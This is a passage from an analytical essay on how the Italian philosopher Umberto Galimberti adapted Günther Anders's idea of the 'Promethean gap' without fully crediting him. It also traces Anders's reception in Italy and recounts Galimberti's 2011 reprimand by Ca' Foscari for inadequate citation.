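None of this proves that Galimberti hid his debt. His introduction condenses a very long book, and Lanza and Abrahão list Anders among the book's sources. The idea of the gap also had sources other than Anders. Cozzi compares it with the sociologist Georg Simmel's argument that the culture stored in objects can grow without limit, while an individual can absorb only so much of it. Galimberti uses Simmel's terms when he contrasts culture "objectivized" in things with the "subjective culture of individuals", and he does not name Simmel either. Still, he credits Madera for a single formulation about identification, so a reader of the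 introduction could easily assume that the gap, which he credits to no one, is his own idea.

### What Galimberti adds

As a psychoanalyst, Galimberti is interested in what happens to the mind that lags behind. He argues that people used to form an inner life from their own experience of a limited part of the world. Now the media supply everyone with the same world, so inner life comes to match the common picture. People in technical society are also expected to strengthen their intellect at the expense of their emotions. In Galimberti's version of the gap, feeling itself declines as production grows. Anders also thought that life with machines dulls people, but the gap he defined would open even if nobody's feelings had weakened, because events have grown too large.

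A better education might help people if they are numb because their emotional life has become poor, but not if six million is too many for even the most sensitive person alive to take in. Galimberti uses both explanations without saying how much of the numbness each one accounts for.

Galimberti also connects the gap with Friedrich Nietzsche's distinction between active and passive nihilism. He calls technology active nihilism because it does things without a purpose, and he calls people who look on coldly passive nihilists. This is doubtful, because Nietzsche's passive nihilism is a form of resignation, as Galimberti himself says, and a bomber pilot who cannot feel the death of a city has not resigned himself to anything. Anders even thought that modern people are incapable of nihilism. In his essay on *Waiting for Godot*, he says that Beckett's two tramps go on waiting because they cannot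 give up the idea that their lives have meaning.

Galimberti's third addition concerns foresight. Prometheus's name means "he who thinks in advance", but technology has ended up depriving people of foresight. He says the future was unforeseeable in antiquity because people knew too little, and is unforeseeable today because they can do too much. He objects to Weber's ethics of responsibility on this ground, and extends the objection to the philosopher Hans Jonas, who revived that ethics in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979).

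The objection works better against Weber than against Jonas. In a passage that Cozzi quotes from the same book, Jonas writes that our power to act exceeds our power to foresee, and also our power to value and judge. Galimberti is therefore using a premise that Jonas already accepts. To refute Jonas, Galimberti would have to show that the duties Jonas derives from this premise are useless, which he does not attempt in the introduction.

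Failing to foresee something is also different from failing to imagine it in Anders's sense. The chemists who introduced CFCs as refrigerants around 1930 did not know that these gases would damage the ozone layer, but they might have found out through more research. The physicists who built the hydrogen bomb could calculate its blast quite well. If Anders is right, they needed a greater capacity to feel what they already knew, rather than more information, to grasp what they were making.

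### Remedies

Anders wanted people to enlarge this capacity on purpose. One chapter of his first volume is titled "The training of moral imagination and the plasticity of feeling". He thought this was possible because feelings have a history and can change. But he also said there had never been any progress in feeling, not even through Christianity. Cozzi thinks this seems to compromise the attempt from the start.

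Anders's model was Claude Eatherly, the American pilot who flew ahead to Hiroshima and reported that the weather was clear enough for the attack. Anders corresponded with him from 1959 to 1961 and called him "in some way our teacher", because Eatherly felt remorse for something in which he had only collaborated. Critics have disputed this account of Eatherly's life. If it is true, one man could feel some of what he had helped to do, though the feeling nearly destroyed him.

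Anders also tried to close the gap by limiting what people produce, and he campaigned against nuclear weapons. He did not expect a final victory. In a short text of 1975, which Astone discusses, he argues that even after complete nuclear disarmament people would still know how to build the bomb, because they cannot unlearn what they have learned to do.

Galimberti keeps only the enlarging of the mind, or "psychic amplification", and does not expect it to bring mastery of technology. He proposes no exercises or campaign, which is consistent with his view that politics can no longer direct technical development, only guarantee it. His position is close to the most modest sentence in Anders's introduction, where Anders says that even if we cannot guide the hand of our fate, we should not give up watching its fingers.

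Understanding may still do some good on Galimberti's account. Without it, he writes, each of us stays trapped in an "individual irresponsibility" that lets the totalitarianism of technology proceed undisturbed. Presumably a man who makes anti-personnel mines might refuse to continue if he understood what they are for. Galimberti doesn't develop this thought, although it is the closest he comes in the introduction to saying what anyone should do.

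### Is Galimberti a technopessimist?

Lanza and Abrahão argue that he is not, but the passages they quote about adaptation, anticipation and imagination do not support a claim that strong. For adaptation, they cite Galimberti's biological argument, which shows only that technology kept humans alive. They also quote him saying that individuals can now fit into the apparatus without explicitly trying to adapt, which sounds more like surrender than resistance.

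On anticipation, Lanza and Abrahão quote Galimberti's example of the glass that can be a container or a weapon. The example explains how things get their meaning, but it does not show that people can anticipate the effects of modern technology, and Galimberti says that they no longer can. Similarly, he praises imagination for making absent things present, but he complains that production has overtaken it. Lanza and Abrahão then suggest that psychic expansion could help people invent ways to prevent their own extinction, but the sentence they quote in support says that this expansion is "far from being sufficient to dominate technique".

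Lanza and Abrahão are right that Galimberti is not an enemy of technology. In his introduction he grants that advanced societies offer individuals far more choices than simpler ones do. If a technopessimist is someone who sees only harm in technology, as they assume, Galimberti is not one. But that definition is so demanding that even Anders might not meet it. In 1956 he complained that anyone who criticised a device at once got a reputation as a ridiculous machine-breaker. If a technopessimist is instead someone who doubts that people can regain control of technology, the word describes Galimberti well.

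## How Galimberti spread Anders's ideas in Italy and how he credits his sources

The first volume of *L'uomo è antiquato* came out in Italian in 1963, when Galimberti was still a student and 36 years before his *Psiche e techne*, so he did not introduce Anders to Italy. He may have brought Anders's ideas to people who would never have read Anders himself, but that is harder to check.

### Anders in Italian

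Anders first reached Italian readers as a writer on the atomic bomb. Cozzi cites two Italian titles from 1961, Anders's diary of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and his correspondence with Claude Eatherly. According to Latini (2011), in *La dialettica della violenza*, the political philosopher Norberto Bobbio introduced and reviewed Anders's books in Italy.

Cozzi lists hardly any Italian titles from the 25 years after 1963, but at least ten from 1988 to 1997. They include the letter to Klaus Eichmann (1995) and the second volume of *L'uomo è antiquato* (1992), published the year Anders died. Cozzi lists only what he used, so he may have left some translations out, but a good part of these translations clearly came out before *Psiche e techne*.

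Anders calls technology the subject of history in the second volume, which had been available in Italian for only seven years by 1999. Galimberti, who had translated Jaspers, could read it in German.

The Turin publisher Bollati Boringhieri reissued both volumes in 2003. In *Ci vuole coraggio* (Nazione Indiana, July 2003), the literary critic Carla Benedetti called them the most radical and detailed critique of technology from the 1950s to the late 1970s. Anders was her example of how twentieth-century critics of a technology were almost automatically called reactionaries.

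Galimberti may have prompted this reissue, which came four years after his own big book, but the timing could also have other explanations. The centenary of Anders's birth fell in 2002, and publishers like such occasions. In 2003 the Turin philosopher Pier Paolo Portinaro also published a study of Anders, *Il principio disperazione* ("The principle of despair").

### Why Italians neglected him, and what changed

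Latini partly blames Anders himself. Anders scorned an academic career, kept his distance from thinkers close to him, such as Adorno and Arendt, and exaggerated on principle, which earned him a reputation as a Cassandra.

At the end of his life, Anders also shocked many of his admirers. In *Gewalt. Ja oder nein* ("Violence: yes or no", 1987), he argued that nuclear weapons and nuclear power stations had put humanity in a state of emergency. He reasoned that people threatened with death may defend themselves, and that this right covers violence against those who prepare, or merely accept, the annihilation of millions. He dismissed non-violent protests as "happenings" that frighten nobody. The peace movement had regarded him as one of its spokesmen, and Latini considers the book crucial to his poor reception.

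Galimberti's version of Anders is much easier to accept. He kept the diagnosis that people cannot feel what they are doing, which a newspaper reader can easily agree with, and left out the conclusion that someone may have to stop them by force. Anders himself had not reached that conclusion in 1956, when, as Latini points out, he still relied on persuasion.

In *L'uomo e la (sua) fine*, a collection from a 2012 conference in Frascati, Latini and Meccariello (2014) say that academics and publishers have only recently begun to pay attention to Anders. They think his political campaigning is well known but his philosophy and fiction still get too little notice. Ragni (2014), reviewing the collection, is more confident and announces an "Anders-Renaissance". He thinks a vague and unjustified distrust had held up discussion of Anders in Italy and elsewhere until scholars such as Portinaro began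 to fill the gap. Yet Ragni also thinks Anders's philosophical theses suffer from a "congenital" theoretical weakness, so perhaps some of the distrust was justified.

These scholars also argue with Anders. Ragni wants to divide the Promethean gap in two, using Kant's distinction between the mathematical sublime, which is too large to take in, and the dynamical sublime, which is too powerful to resist. On this reading, people fail to picture the system of production as a whole, and they separately fail to feel or judge what it does, such as producing a bomb. Kant thought an overwhelming sight finally makes us aware of our own reason and moral calling, but Ragni finds no such outcome in Anders.

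Latini and Meccariello report that one of their contributors, Vincenzo Cuomo, finds something secretly theological in Anders's thesis that technology is the subject of history. Cuomo contrasts Anders with Adorno, for whom any talk of a subject has to refer to human subjects. Galimberti repeats Anders's thesis, so he needs to answer these objections too. He might mind the charge of theology less than Anders would, since he believes that modern science grew out of the biblical idea of dominion.

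Mario Costa, another contributor, asks who or what technology devastates if there is no human nature. Anders has a fairly good reply, because people without a fixed nature can still lose the freedom to set their own standards. Galimberti also denies that human nature is stable, but he can't use this reply as easily if people have already become nothing but their functions.

### Galimberti's public

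Galimberti had the larger audience. *Umberto Galimberti Anestesia* (carlaita, 2026), a post on a literary website, dates his work for the national newspaper *la Repubblica* from 1995, four years before *Psiche e techne*. Heos.it lists popular books on the emotions, young people and the myths of our time, and one he wrote with the children's author Anna Vivarelli. His *L'uomo nell'età della tecnica*, at 62 pages and six euros, presents the argument about technology in a form short and inexpensive enough for nearly anyone.

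At 84, he also lectures often. Giornale di Brescia's *Galimberti e la metamorfosi della verità* (2026) reports a big turnout in Brescia on 29 August 2026, when he traced the idea of truth from the Greeks to the "persuasion sold as truth" of today's populists. Four weeks later he spoke on the same subject in the Trieste opera house. According to Poljsak (2026), in *Galimberti*, he shared that evening with the archaeologist Lambros Malafouris, who argued that handling stone shaped how early toolmakers thought, so they were not simply carrying out a finished idea. Galimberti is booked to lecture on the illusion of freedom in Anzio, a town south of Rome, in January 2027. Sacchetto (2026), in *Umberto Galimberti torna ad Anzio*, says that he is returning after a success there the year before.

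It is less clear how much of this spreads Anders's ideas. Galimberti's disagreement with Heidegger is about truth, which has less to do with the Promethean gap. Even when Galimberti writes about numbness, he can mean something different from Anders. The passage that carlaita quotes from his popular book *L'ospite inquietante* ("The disquieting guest") calls anaesthesia the subtlest and most widespread of pleasures, and gives the example of someone lighting a cigarette to dull boredom or stress. This smoker wants to get rid of a feeling, whereas Anders's bomber crew never had the feeling at all.

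Heos.it's *L'etica del viandante* (2023) describes a more ambitious, 480-page book for the general public. In it, Galimberti argues that the only ethics left in the technical age is that of the wayfarer, who, unlike a traveller, has no destination. Anders would have had trouble with this advice because he had a destination, a world without nuclear war, even though he did not know whether his campaign could succeed.

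Galimberti names Anders in the introduction to *Psiche e techne* in 1999 and, as Arendt's husband, in a 2014 interview with IHU On-Line. He wasn't alone in approaching Anders through her. Franco Volpi, a philosopher who edited Heidegger's works in Italian, reviewed the reissued volumes in *la Repubblica* on 17 May, presumably in 2003. He was mildly criticised in a note on the website of the Fondazione Bassetti, a Milan foundation concerned with innovation, for making too much of the relations between Heidegger, Anders and Arendt.

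The same note is the best evidence of Galimberti's influence on how Italians read Anders. After quoting Volpi on the Promethean gap, the writer recognises in Anders a theme that Galimberti had "recently" taken up, the growing independence of technology from human beings. So at least one Italian reader knew the theme from Galimberti before meeting it in Anders. But the writer calls the theme *Heideggerian*, which suggests that Galimberti had prepared this reader for Anders's ideas without making clear that they were Anders's.

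One website note can't establish a general pattern, and no study seems to have measured Galimberti's share in Anders's Italian success. Possible measures include how often Italian articles on Anders cite Galimberti, or whether sales of *L'uomo è antiquato* rose after 1999. Latini and Meccariello do not mention him in their introduction, and he is not among their contributors. Ragni doesn't mention him either, although he says that Anders has found readers well beyond the specialists. Galimberti may well have sent some of those readers to Anders. Academics may overlook how a newspaper writer helps an author find readers, since footnotes rarely record it.

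Ragni quotes Anders describing his own way of working as a hybrid of metaphysics and journalism, which makes this oversight a little ironic. Anders wrote about television and the hydrogen bomb because they were in front of him, and he wanted people outside the universities to read him. Galimberti, as a philosopher with a newspaper column, is reasonably well placed to continue that ambition.

Other Italian writers have used Anders independently of Galimberti. Writing about a new edition of Anders's *Philosophical Shorthand Notes* (*Stenogrammi filosofici*), Demichelis (2023), in *Günther Anders, filosofo ‘scortese’*, wonders what he would have thought of ChatGPT, to which people hand over the effort of thinking. Demichelis describes a "techno-capitalism" in which technology and capital serve each other, whereas Galimberti thinks that technology has outgrown even profit. Belloni (2023), in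 *Una “macchina curiosa”*, reads Anders together with Kafka's story "In the Penal Colony" to ask what law can do about artificial intelligence. Isola quotes Anders's remark that we are utopians in reverse in *A fin di bene*, a set of slides for a talk on artificial intelligence. All three name Anders openly, so readers can trace the ideas back to his work.

### The reprimand from Ca' Foscari

Galimberti's own university has criticised the way he cites. According to Blitz Quotidiano, an Italian news site, the academic senate of Ca' Foscari received a complaint that he systematically copied and pasted in his scholarly work without adequately citing his sources. At the end of May Agostino Cortesi, the deputy rector for evaluation, asked him to answer the accusations of "book cloning" in writing, and Galimberti replied on 8 June.

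The university announced the outcome on 22 July, most probably in 2011, when Carlo Carraro was rector (2009 to 2014). Its advisory board closed the case with a formal reprimand and urged Galimberti to cite his sources systematically in his scholarly texts, as is accepted practice in Italy and abroad. Carraro compared the inquiry to the anti-plagiarism software that the university had introduced for students, and said that the university examined its teachers' work with the same care.

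Ca' Foscari also accepted much of Galimberti's defence. It said that his reply had clarified "most of the episodes" attributed to him, and that he had shown he had already corrected missing citations in later editions. This is milder than the complaint, but it doesn't clear him, because the corrections show that earlier editions lacked citations, and "most" leaves some episodes unexplained.

The university's statement, as Blitz Quotidiano quotes it, does not name the writers he had failed to cite, so it gives no grounds for saying that any of the cases concerned Heidegger, Jaspers or Anders. At most, the finding by a board of his own colleagues that he had left out citations elsewhere makes both an innocent oversight and a careless habit easier to believe as explanations for any failure to credit Anders.

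Latini writes that some people found it more convenient to plunder Anders in secret than to cite him. She names nobody, and it would be unfair to treat the remark as an accusation against Galimberti, who did cite Anders, though not often enough.

A resemblance to Anders would not by itself prove a debt either. In his essay in *L'uomo e la (sua) fine*, Antonio Stefano Caridi discusses the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who wrote in 2002 that we have acquired the means to destroy the planet without changing how we think about it. This is very nearly the gap Anders described, but Caridi says that Dupuy did not know Anders's work at the time. When Dupuy discovered it in 2005, he acknowledged the similarity and made Anders one of his main references.

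Galimberti can't claim this kind of independence, because he names Anders in the same introduction where he describes the gap without crediting him for it. The English version, published in 2012, probably a year after the reprimand, still doesn't credit him. But it translates a text from 1999, and Galimberti may not have helped prepare it.
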